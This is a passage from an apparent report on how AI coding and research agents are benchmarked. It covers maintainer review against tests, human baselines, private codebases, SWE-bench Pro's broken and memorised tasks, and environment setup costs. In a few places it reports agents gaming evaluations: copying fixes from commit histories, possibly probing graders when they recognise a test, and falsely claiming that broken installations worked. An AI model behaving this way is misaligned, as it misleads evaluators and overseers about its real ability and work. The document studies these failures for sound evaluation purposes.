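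The exact pass rates deserve some caution. Lin and colleagues kept only tasks of medium or high difficulty, so the rates don't describe a typical request. But the summary of earlier requests makes the tasks easier than real work, where nobody gives the agent a list of the decisions still in force. The rates also depend on the judge. Two other language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, judged the same items and disagreed on 7.2% of them, or about one item per task. In 91% of those disagreements, DeepSeek failed the item and Qwen passed it. With so many runs failing by one or two items, a stricter judge could lower the pass rates considerably. The ranking was more stable, and GPT-6.1-Sol came first under every judge.

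### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Most coding benchmarks judge code by running tests, but maintainers of real projects also care about documentation, style and whether they can change the code later. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large public projects, stdlib-js (about 8 million lines) and hypothesis (about 100,000 lines). The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

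An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had problems with formatting or similar rules. One had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four usable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

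This was a small study of one early-2025 model, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. It also did not measure how often the same reviewers would have rejected human work. A follow-up by METR (2026) addressed most of these problems. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers did not know which solutions were human.

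Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the scores from the tests.

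METR didn't allow for uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human solutions, that figure could be off by about 13 points in either direction, which would put the gap at roughly 16 to 30 points, still substantial at the lower end.

METR does not consider this a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the code. Newer models also made different mistakes, and the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly better code quality. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the remaining problems.

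The problem persisted in mid-2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 public projects, who also turned their own review standards into grading rules. A solution that breaks any essential rule gets zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading in the updated benchmark combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric, which covers project conventions as well as correct behaviour.

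One task is to add a function and use it to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, the message will split. A maintainer might well reject this code, even though a test of the program's output can't catch the problem.

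These scores don't measure how many of the solutions would pass on tests alone, and the headline figure comes from tasks chosen for their difficulty. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, also develops a coding agent, Devin. Review standards are also partly a matter of taste, as METR found when maintainers rejected about a third of the human solutions. The scores are better evidence that test-only grading still misses problems than of how much it misses.

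For machine learning research, the size of the effect is harder to guess. METR points out that large, mature projects need stricter standards than much other software. Research code often has few tests and little documentation, so its owner might not mind if an agent adds none, but would mind very much if the agent changed the loss function without saying so. A grader for research tasks should probably use a reviewer's checklist, an idea taken from these studies, with checks like those in ARE-bench.

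### How context changes the human baseline

Knowing a codebase also affects how long a task takes a person, and evaluators use those times to describe what an agent can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR engineers who maintained a private repository were 5 to 18 times faster at resolving its issues than skilled contractors who were new to the code. The comparison used recent issues that the models could not have seen.

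The original paper confirms the range, but contractors' times exist for only four issues. The extra minutes in the table are calculated from the published times.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra minutes | Quality of the contractor's work (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 | 1.0 |
| Correct a statistical weighting | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
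| Second part of a two-part issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

The smallest ratio is also the least reliable, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could merge it, and finishing it would have taken more time.

The difference looks more like a fixed amount of added time than a multiplier. The contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on every issue, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. If learning the codebase takes about an hour and a half, a task that takes a maintainer eight hours might take a newcomer nine and a half, a ratio of 1.2. Four short issues can't establish this, and some long tasks probably require much more background knowledge. But applying a factor of 5 to 18 to tasks of every length would be a mistake.

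The choice of baseline still makes a large difference for short tasks. Adding the comments took a maintainer five minutes, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed in all of about 30 attempts. The contractor took 93 minutes, which makes those failures much less surprising. Across the issues, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Kwa and colleagues suggest that their measurements better reflect the work of someone with little context than that of someone who knows the code.

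Witkin concludes that the human times behind METR's measurements are inflated, and that the reported abilities of models therefore are too. That is fair if the question is whether an agent could replace an experienced team member, but less fair if it would replace a new contractor, who would also have to learn the code. Evaluators therefore have to specify which person they are comparing the agent with. Today's agents are much stronger than the three in this experiment, but that doesn't affect the difference between the two groups of people.

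When code is new, nobody has the head start that comes from already knowing it, and Kwa and colleagues designed their main tasks to need relatively little context. This makes the human completion times consistent, but they apply to work that a newcomer can start almost immediately. An agent that can do an eight-hour task of this kind can't necessarily do eight hours of a maintainer's work in a project with years of history.

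### The case for small codebases

The main argument for leaving all this out is that it makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent fails to speed up a training program of 300 lines, it probably lacked the right idea or couldn't implement it. In a repository of 300,000 lines, it might have had the right idea but never found the file it needed to change. An evaluator who wants to know whether models are getting better at research may reasonably want a score that doesn't depend on navigating a large codebase.

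Small training tasks are also easier to grade because they can end in a single number, such as a running time or an error on hidden data. METR notes that automatic tests run quickly, can be reused, and don't require anyone to read the code. By comparison, the maintainers who contributed to FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the full set. ARE-bench needs a separate judgement for each of its 1,173 items every time a model attempts the full set.

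Running costs are a weaker argument for small codebases than one might expect. An ARE-bench run cost about $0.20 to $5.69 in model use for the models with published figures, so three attempts at all 75 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost around $1,300. Training hardware is often the larger expense in machine learning tasks. A small codebase reduces that expense if it also trains a small model, and the savings can pay for more repeated runs. But only eight of the 75 tasks use a GPU, which suggests that much everyday research work doesn't need one.

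A tidy benchmark could also be good enough for tracking progress, even if its scores are too high. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes on its own or a single mistake can ruin the attempt. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds generally, tidy benchmarks overstate what agents can do but still measure how fast they are improving.

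Witkin draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. He thinks METR's main result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure is a fair warning about the models' level of ability, but it isn't adjusted for how long the tasks take, and it doesn't contradict the similar trends in the two halves.

The later study with maintainers provides weak evidence that the trends differ. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, so it is still unclear whether tidy benchmarks give the right trend.

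Small codebases seem best suited to comparing agents on a specific skill, and least suited to predicting how useful an agent will be in someone's project. Evaluators could also estimate how much the surrounding code lowers an agent's score by comparing its scores on two versions of the same research problem. One version might contain only the slow training program, and the other might place that program inside a large working project, with the same reference solution and time limit.

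### Tidying in adapted repositories

Starting from public code isn't enough to get a realistic codebase. Researchers often tidy a project before they release it, and benchmark builders then remove more, as ResearchGym did to hide the withheld methods.

Builders also choose tidier problems. SWE-bench Verified keeps only well-specified issues that tests can check. METR's study of stdlib-js and hypothesis selected issues whose original authors had written tests, and METR prepared a working environment for each so the agent didn't have to install anything. These choices are sensible for a fair test, but they remove some of the difficulty of real work.

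Benchmarks built from real work can still lose its untidiness. According to Lin and colleagues, RealClawBench, which is based on developers' sessions with agents, rewrites the requests into standalone instructions and cleans the workspaces. Their comparison of benchmarks counts *SUPER* and the hand-made *Act As a Real Researcher* as starting from work in progress, but not SWE-bench or ResearchGym, although both of those use public repositories. Whether a benchmark keeps the untidiness of real work seems to depend more on how its builders prepare the files than on where the files came from.

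Someone writing a codebase from scratch could add some of the missing features on purpose. The builder of the slow training program could include an outdated version of the script, a log from a failed attempt at a fix, and a note that the articles must stay in date order. The grader would then have to check that the agent respected the note. Such additions take little work, but they reflect one person's idea of a messy project and are more predictable than real clutter, so an agent might learn to spot planted files.

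A model may also detect from artificial surroundings that it is being tested. A folder containing only a task description, a data script and a grader looks much like a benchmark. A model that recognises a test might work harder than usual, or it might look for weaknesses in the grader and neglect anything the grader is unlikely to check, so its score could rise or fall.

Even with realistic files, a model may recognize that it is being tested. The CylindFormer task has a real project's files, but its instructions forbid the agent to read hidden assessment materials or change the scoring program. None of the comparisons above varied such cues, so they can't show how much recognizing a test affects scores. An evaluator could measure this effect by running the same task with and without the cues, then comparing the scores and how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning.

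## Real code that was never public

Code that a company or research group wrote for its own work and never released seems to avoid the trade-off between realism and novelty. It has the size, old decisions and unwritten rules that purpose-built codebases lack. No model should have trained on it, so a high score shouldn't come from having memorized the files or the fix. The agent can have full internet access, because the answer isn't online.

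Few people can run a test built on a private codebase, and even fewer can check it. Outsiders usually can't download the tasks and look for faults, as they could with tasks from a public repository, so they have to take the owner's word for the score, the quality of the tasks and the claim that no model has seen the code.

### Who has private code

The most obvious source of private code is a company's own repositories. Jarmak describes large organisations where work spans many repositories, no single account can access all of them, and the tests take too long to run in full after every change. Public benchmarks rarely have these features, and Jarmak considers it an open question whether results from a single public repository carry over to these organisations.

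An AI laboratory can also test models on changes its researchers have made to its internal code. It restores the repository to its state before a change, asks the model to make the change, and runs the tests. This comes close to measuring whether a model can do the laboratory's own work, but the laboratory is testing its own product on tasks nobody else can see, and it decides which results to publish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI left this out of its 81-page system card.

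Researchers can lend a project to an evaluator before they publish it. Once it is public, outsiders can check the test, but later models can also train on the project.

Evaluators can also buy code. TechSpot describes a growing market in the records of failed start-ups, though buyers mainly want them for training models. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups close down, now also licenses their source code, emails, documents and Slack messages to AI developers. It has arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year, and each company received between $10,000 and $100,000, according to Forbes figures that TechSpot cites.

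| Source of the code | Who can run the test | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company repositories | The company, on any model it allows to read its code | Its own staff |
| A laboratory's internal changes | The laboratory, mostly on its own models | Its own staff, and any auditor it lets in |
| Unpublished research | An evaluator the researchers trust | The researchers at first, and anyone after publication |
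| Code bought from start-ups | The buyer | The buyer, and others only if the contract allows it |

### SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial tasks

SWE-bench Pro contains bought code and public code prepared in the same way. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in which an agent must fix a bug or add a feature. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The benchmark has three parts:

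- The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, and anyone can download it.
- The held-out part has 858 tasks from another 12 open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps these tasks private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their agents to the public ones.
- The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 repositories that Scale AI bought from early-stage start-ups. It publishes the scores but can't release the code for legal reasons.

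The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expect this requirement to discourage AI developers from training on the repositories, though it cannot prevent it. In February 2026, OpenAI found that models had memorised some of the public tasks, though this was much less common than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

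All six model settings with published scores on both parts did worse on the commercial code.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
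| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

These public scores come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The paper's main results are much higher, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7%, but *SWE-Bench Pro* from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, indicates that those runs had up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Comparing 42.7% with the commercial 9.1% would therefore be misleading. Scale Labs uses the lower public figure when it compares Claude Opus 4.1 on the two parts.

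The fall could reflect difficulty as well as memory. Models may have seen the public code and can't have seen the start-ups' code, but the two parts also differ in difficulty, and Deng and colleagues didn't build the commercial part as a matched control. A start-up's product may have less documentation, more complicated business rules or a different mix of programming languages. Deng and colleagues attribute the low commercial scores to the difficulty of finding one's way around company code.

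The falls are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.1, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5.4 points, slightly more than the difference itself. The choice of repositories adds uncertainty. Scale Labs reports that every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models solved more than half in others. If success rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing 11 repositories with 18 gives a margin of error of about 11 points, enough to cover every fall in the table.

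The wording of the tasks matters even more. Scale AI's staff listed the requirements for each task and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests expect. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Slightly less complete instructions in the commercial part could therefore produce much of the gap, even if the code were no harder and memorization had no effect.

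The held-out part could help separate these explanations. Its code is public but its tasks are not, so a lower score there than on the public part would suggest that developers had tuned their agents to the released tasks. If scores fell further on the commercial part, the cause would have to be the code itself or the quality of the tasks. Scale Labs says it won't publish held-out results on its public leaderboards.

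A gap still appears with newer models. *SWE-bench Pro*, a September 2026 summary of the leaderboards by the software vendor Morph, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public part and 51.5% on the commercial part. The strongest models of late 2026 may not have a gap this large, since Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on a second version of the benchmark, which uses public repositories.

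### Faults that outsiders can find only in public tasks

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July 2026 audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The audit covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined these in the original repositories, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task.

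The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public part) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, and others check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Some instructions are incomplete or misleading.

The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 23 to 25% of the public tasks were broken in ways that could make a correct solution fail, not counting tasks whose main fault was a test that checked too little. A model that failed all of these broken tasks could score at most about 75 to 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have inferred the missing details from nearby code, guessed them or memorized them. Memorization could help only on the public part, so faulty tests may have widened the gap between the public and commercial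 scores.

Nobody outside Scale AI and its partners can make the same check on the commercial tasks, though outsiders can check the public part without OpenAI's resources. One person's audit, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

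There is no particular reason to expect fewer faults in the commercial part. OpenAI attributes many of the problems to using real code changes as tasks. Developers often settle the details of a change in long discussions, and they write tests for that change rather than for every valid solution. Private projects work in much the same way. OpenAI therefore hopes for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

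According to The Decoder, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An agent can do the same in a private repository if the evaluator leaves in the commits made after the task's starting point.

### Code review in two company repositories

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested code review on much larger private codebases. They gave agents proposed changes that contained a bug and asked for a written review without mentioning the bug. The agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified a bug that developers had confirmed and fixed. Three language models judged by majority vote whether a comment matched the bug.

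The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 public projects and 800 from two repositories that one large company uses for collaboration and productivity software. The company's repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects.

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in the public projects. Yang and colleagues tested four leading models on the company's code and report that performance dropped by up to 25.5%. They think this is partly because the company's bugs were of a different kind. In the public projects, a reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs just by reading the change, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. Finding the rest required checking other files, knowing the project or running the program.

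This difference in visibility explains only 20% of the performance gap, roughly as expected. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of catching a visible bug are 2.6 times as high as for other bugs, enough to raise a 60% chance to about 80%. Lowering the share of visible bugs by 23 percentage points would therefore lower the overall score by only about 5 points.

The remaining 80% could have several causes. Yang and colleagues suggest that company code requires specialised knowledge that isn't in the models' training data. Models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes, since those tasks date from 2015 to 2026. Repository size had no significant effect after Yang and colleagues controlled for the size of the change and other features, but few public projects come close to 100,000 files, so size may still matter at that scale. As with SWE-bench Pro, the drop is good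 evidence that public scores can be too optimistic for company code, but only weak evidence of how much memorisation contributes to the difference.

Newer models did better on both the company's code and the public projects. This supports the idea that a public benchmark can track progress even when its scores are too high.

Outsiders can't rerun the 800 company tasks, but they can reuse the method, which collects bugs from a repository's own history. Yang and colleagues encourage developers to build a version from their own code. Similar drops at several unrelated companies would make the finding much stronger, even if nobody could verify each company's exact score.

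### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues' "shadow evaluation" relies on private research questions rather than private code. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but weren't yet public. An agent tried to answer each question and write a paper, which the original authors then graded as if they were conference reviewers.

Each agent received the research question, six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The list of what they received doesn't include any starting code from the original projects, so the agents had to write their own code or find public code to build on. This starting point is closer to AIRS-Bench than to an adapted repository. The evaluation didn't need a list of blocked websites because the original findings weren't online.

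The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out using small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

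These results provide little evidence about how agents handle a private codebase, because the agents didn't have one. The original researchers had spent months on their questions and presumably had data, working scripts and failed attempts to learn from. An agent with those files might have been less likely to settle for a tiny dataset. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by giving a second agent the original researchers' code from early in the project. ARE-bench does include a researcher's workspace, but the agent has to carry out only one request.

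The grading has weaknesses too. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. One of the original papers became public after the experiments, so Kirgis and colleagues could release the agent's paper and detailed logs for other experts to judge. They are withholding the same material for the other paper.

### Privacy, licences and the choice of projects

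Working code often comes with personal information. Commit messages contain names, and a project's chat history may include complaints, personal news or customers' details. SimpleClosure removes identifying information before it licenses a company's records, but Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Forbes that the privacy issues are still substantial. His organisation has asked for more federal oversight of how AI companies obtain and use training data. Removing commit and chat messages also makes an evaluation less realistic, because they may be the only record of why the code works as it does.

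Licences can limit research even when the evaluator has paid for the code. To avoid leaking the commercial code, Deng and colleagues analysed agents' failures only on the public tasks, so they have no comparable breakdown for the commercial tasks, where an explanation would be most useful. A company's codebase may also include code licensed from other firms that the company has no right to pass on.

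The owners decide which projects an evaluator can use, so the selection is narrow. Yang and colleagues had two repositories from one company, and Kirgis and colleagues had two papers. Start-ups that have closed are not a random sample either. Their code may be only a few years old, and the people who could explain it have left.

### Exposure during and after the test

Private code often stops being fully private when somebody tests a model on it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, every file the agent reads goes to that developer. The evaluator can ask for a contract that forbids storage and training, or use a model that runs on the evaluator's own machines, which excludes most leading models. Scale Labs lists a model on its leaderboards only if the model's developer is encountering the prompts for the first time. This precaution is sensible, but it means each private test loses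 some of its value with use.

The code may have reached a model provider through an AI coding assistant before the evaluation began. Many companies already use these assistants, and ARE-bench's workspaces all come from projects in which researchers were working with an agent. The provider doesn't necessarily train on such code, but only the provider can be sure. Yang and colleagues say the company's repositories are certainly not in the models' training data. They are better placed to know than outsiders, but readers can't verify the claim.

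The trade in start-up code creates a more direct risk. AI developers use such records to build simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks, so an evaluator might buy a codebase in which a developer's agent has already practised. The evaluator should ask for exclusive rights and find out who has already had access. The completion test could also show whether a model can recite the code, but it would expose a few more snippets to the developer.

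## The engineering work each route demands

Test builders have to find or design a task, make the code run, confirm a reference result, build a grader, close leaks and keep everything working, whether they write the code from scratch or adapt an existing repository. The source of the code determines which of these stages take the most time.

| Stage | Public repository | New code | Private codebase |
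|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or designing the task | Search many projects and reject most | Invent a problem with room for improvement | Find a willing owner and agree terms |
| Making the code run | Repair old packages, find the data and weights | Little work, since the builder chooses the packages | Repair packages and replace internal services |
| Confirming a reference result | Rerun the published experiment (and write a solution for an extension task) | Write a solution and measure it | Rerun the owner's own change or experiment |
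| Building the grader | Check and adapt existing scripts | Write and test everything | Adapt the owner's tests, add unwritten rules |
| Closing leaks | Deal with history, network, paper and forks | Keep the files private | Remove later commits and personal data |
| Upkeep | Maintain packages and replace exposed tasks | Maintain packages and secrecy | Maintain packages, secrecy and permissions |

Adapting a repository saves the builder from writing most of the code and, in a removal task, the reference solution. But the builder has to find a suitable repository, repair it and hide an answer that is already public. Writing new code largely avoids this work.

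### How many candidates survive the search

For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers. GPT-5 filled in a form for each one, with details such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed, and the team checked 100 of the forms by hand. They then filtered out surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and experiments that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory, which left 90 papers. The team read those to check whether the work could be graded objectively, left room for a new method and ran in a realistic time, and kept five.

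That figure makes usable papers look scarcer than they are. The team wanted a small benchmark with varied topics, so some of the 85 papers it turned down at the end might have worked.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, kept a larger share with much less reading. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the new tests before and after applying each fix, and kept the pull request if at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing broke during installation or running. This left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the pull requests collected.

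The two percentages measure different things. The 90,000 pull requests came from 12 popular projects, which supplied about 190 tasks each on average, so the work of installing a project could be reused for many of its tasks. In ResearchGym, every task needed its own repository, environment and grader.

Automated filtering suits software repair because a fix often comes with a test that shows whether it works. A research paper has no such test, and its main result is a number that can take hours of training to reproduce and may change from run to run. Even if the number matches, somebody still has to judge whether the problem leaves room for a better method. The filter for software tasks confirms that the tests accept the original fix, but it doesn't check whether they accept other correct fixes. Many of the faults OpenAI found in its audits were tests that rejected correct fixes.

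Selection rules out far fewer papers when experiments only have to be rerun. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) began with 742 papers highlighted at the ICML 2026 conference, of which 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. It sampled 50 of these and kept 36. Six lacked code or other necessary files, four needed too much computing power and four depended on closed models. At those rates, about 23% of the original papers would qualify. The hardware limit was looser than ResearchGym's (eight H100 GPUs), and papers didn't need to leave room for new ideas.

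Several projects have tried to automate the whole conversion from paper to task. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents reproduce a paper's experiment and turn the reproduced result into the score to beat. In *NatureBench* (2026), agents accept or reject each paper at three stages, and a person confirms the critical corrections. *K2-Horizon* (2026) draws on 300,161 links between papers and code, but its agents look for small slices of each project, partly because the machines that run the tasks have no GPUs.

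*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes 555 automatically generated machine learning tasks, each accepted after a trial run by an agent. GPT-5 then made up to 256 attempts at each task and found a valid solution to 483 (87%). The other 72 may be very hard or may be broken, and a trial run can't show which. *ML-AutoResearch* and *K2-Horizon* both produce tasks for training agents, where a few broken ones probably do little harm, but in an evaluation with 20 tasks, two broken ones would limit even a perfect agent to 90%.

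### Getting research code to run

Installing someone else's research code has long been slow for people too. In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), experienced research staff took two hours to set up the code for a language-processing paper, and the students in the study typically took longer. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (2019) tried some of the most popular repositories of 2018. The researchers couldn't set up one in a few hours because its dependencies were so complicated, and they couldn't run another because Google Drive's rules blocked the dataset download.

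Agents now do much of this work, but an experiment may still fail to run after its libraries install successfully. In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 44 machine learning repositories created since the start of 2024. Each agent started on a machine with two GPUs and their drivers but no machine learning libraries, and could not change the project's code. The installed libraries could use the GPU in 80 to 93% of the repositories, but the project's own training or inference program ran on one GPU in only 42 to 49%. It ran on several GPUs in 34 to 38% of the repositories that supported this. The average attempt took 7 to 13 minutes.

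Much of the gap came from components that have to be compiled for a particular combination of library, GPU software and hardware. Meta's Sapiens project, for example, uses a library called mmcv, which appeared to be installed but lacked a compiled part that training needed. Two agents spent 10 to 12 minutes on the project, built environments of nearly 12 GB each, and both failed on that part.

Three of the four agents also claimed, between 14 and 20 times each, that something worked when it didn't. The fourth, Codex, did so only four times, partly because it left fields blank when it was unsure. A builder who delegates the installation to an agent should therefore run the project's real training program before accepting the result.

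Several newer systems specialise in installation. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among agents that read the repository, plan the installation, write the setup file and repair it after each failed build. *HerAgent* (2026) and *Speculative Forking* (2026) describe other installation systems. The table includes general software projects as well as research code.

| Test | What counted as success | Success rate | Time and cost per attempt |
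|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, four agents | The project's own program runs on one GPU | 42–49% | 7–13 minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues, four models | The environment builds and starts | 67–91% | 12–43 minutes, $0.27–$10.50 |
| *HerAgent* on SetupBench | The benchmark's functional checks pass | 70% | $0.12 |
| *Speculative Forking*, best of four systems | Tests reproduce a bug and confirm its fix | 31% | 28 minutes, $0.05 |

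The rates can't be used to compare the systems, which used different models and repositories. But the lowest rate was measured under the strictest requirement, which is also the closest to what a test builder needs. The best system in *Speculative Forking* submitted an environment as ready in 47% of cases, and about a third of those environments failed verification.

Averaged over four models, EnvAgent produced 43.5 working environments out of 54, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Some of this advantage may come simply from persistence, because the general agents stopped after an average of 23 to 84 seconds, too soon for many rounds of building and repair. Cheng and colleagues also chose models that were old and fairly weak by 2026 standards, to bring out the contribution of the surrounding system. *SetupX* (2026) reports a smaller lead over Claude Code,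 19 percentage points on 100 repositories.

After a repository is installed, the data and models it needs may still be missing. *AutoSOTA* (2026) notes that AI repositories rarely include the large datasets and trained models they need, so its system has a separate stage for finding and downloading them. ResearchEnvBench does not cover this problem because it requires only that the programs work once the data are available.

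Together, these figures suggest that trying to install a project with an agent costs little in model use, even when the attempt fails. Most of the remaining work is probably checking the environments by hand and fixing the installations that the agents couldn't complete.

### Confirming the reference result

Code that runs may still give a different result from the one in the paper. In *ReproBridge*, five people separately tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the 36 papers with help from coding agents. They reproduced 70.3% of the results. Another 12.5% ran but gave incompatible numbers, 12.7% were blocked by missing files, dependencies or faulty code, and 4.4% needed more computing power or access than the team had.

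To decide whether a number matched, Wang, Meng and colleagues calculated the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of the five human results. They accepted any value within

x̄ ± max(2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 × |x̄|).

The factor 2.78 accounts for estimating the spread from only five results, and the square root accounts for the uncertainty in their mean. The accepted range is about three standard deviations on each side of the mean, or 1% of the mean if that is larger. RExBench, which also uses five runs, accepts results within two standard deviations. The wider range would reject fewer correct solutions but accept more that are slightly wrong.

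The main purpose of *ReproBridge* was to save what people and agents learn while getting a project to work. For each paper, Claude Opus 5 produced repaired code, setup instructions, a script to start each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices. This cost an average of $139.61 per paper in model use, not counting GPUs, auditing or maintenance.

Four models then tried to reproduce the results that people had been able to confirm, using either the original repository or the repaired version.

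| Model | Original repository | Repaired version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |

Opus 5's score on the original code shows how much automation has progressed, although the set excludes results that the human team couldn't reproduce. For evaluation, the differences between models matter more. The best and worst models were 21.6 points apart on the original repositories but only 3.9 points apart on the repaired ones. A benchmark that uses an adapted project without repairing it may therefore rank models largely by how well they handle missing instructions and broken packages. Although that skill is useful to measure, a builder who wants to test research ideas should repair the code first.

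The repairs also made later runs cheaper. For the three Claude models, the savings would cover the cost of the repairs after 8 to 13 attempts at the full set of papers. An evaluation that runs seven models three times each makes 21 attempts, which would be enough to recover the cost if the savings on its tasks were similar.

### The hours behind hand-built tasks

Most published labour figures for new tasks come from outside machine learning. *AgentSynth* (2025) compares several sets of agent tasks and gives about 4.4 person-hours per task for OSWorld, which tests desktop software use. It gives 17.1 for TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work and took 3,000 hours for 175 tasks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports at least 1,000 hours for 130 web-search tasks and their grading scripts, or at least 7.7 hours per task.

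Reusing a repository doesn't necessarily make a task quick to build. Maintainers based the software tasks in FrontierCode on their own projects, and each still took more than 40 hours to build. A machine learning task would probably take longer, since the builder also has to write a training program, find a better version of it and repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

Language models can write tasks cheaply, but most of those tasks may be unusable. *EnactToM* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates tasks about what other agents know and believe. The system needed about 13 attempts for every task it kept. Each attempt cost $0.74, which came to $9.70 per accepted task, and the full process took one to two hours of computer time. These tasks don't involve training a model, which would add GPU time to every attempt. Cost estimates for new code should include discarded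 attempts, just as estimates for adapting a repository should include rejected papers.

### Defects in old and new graders

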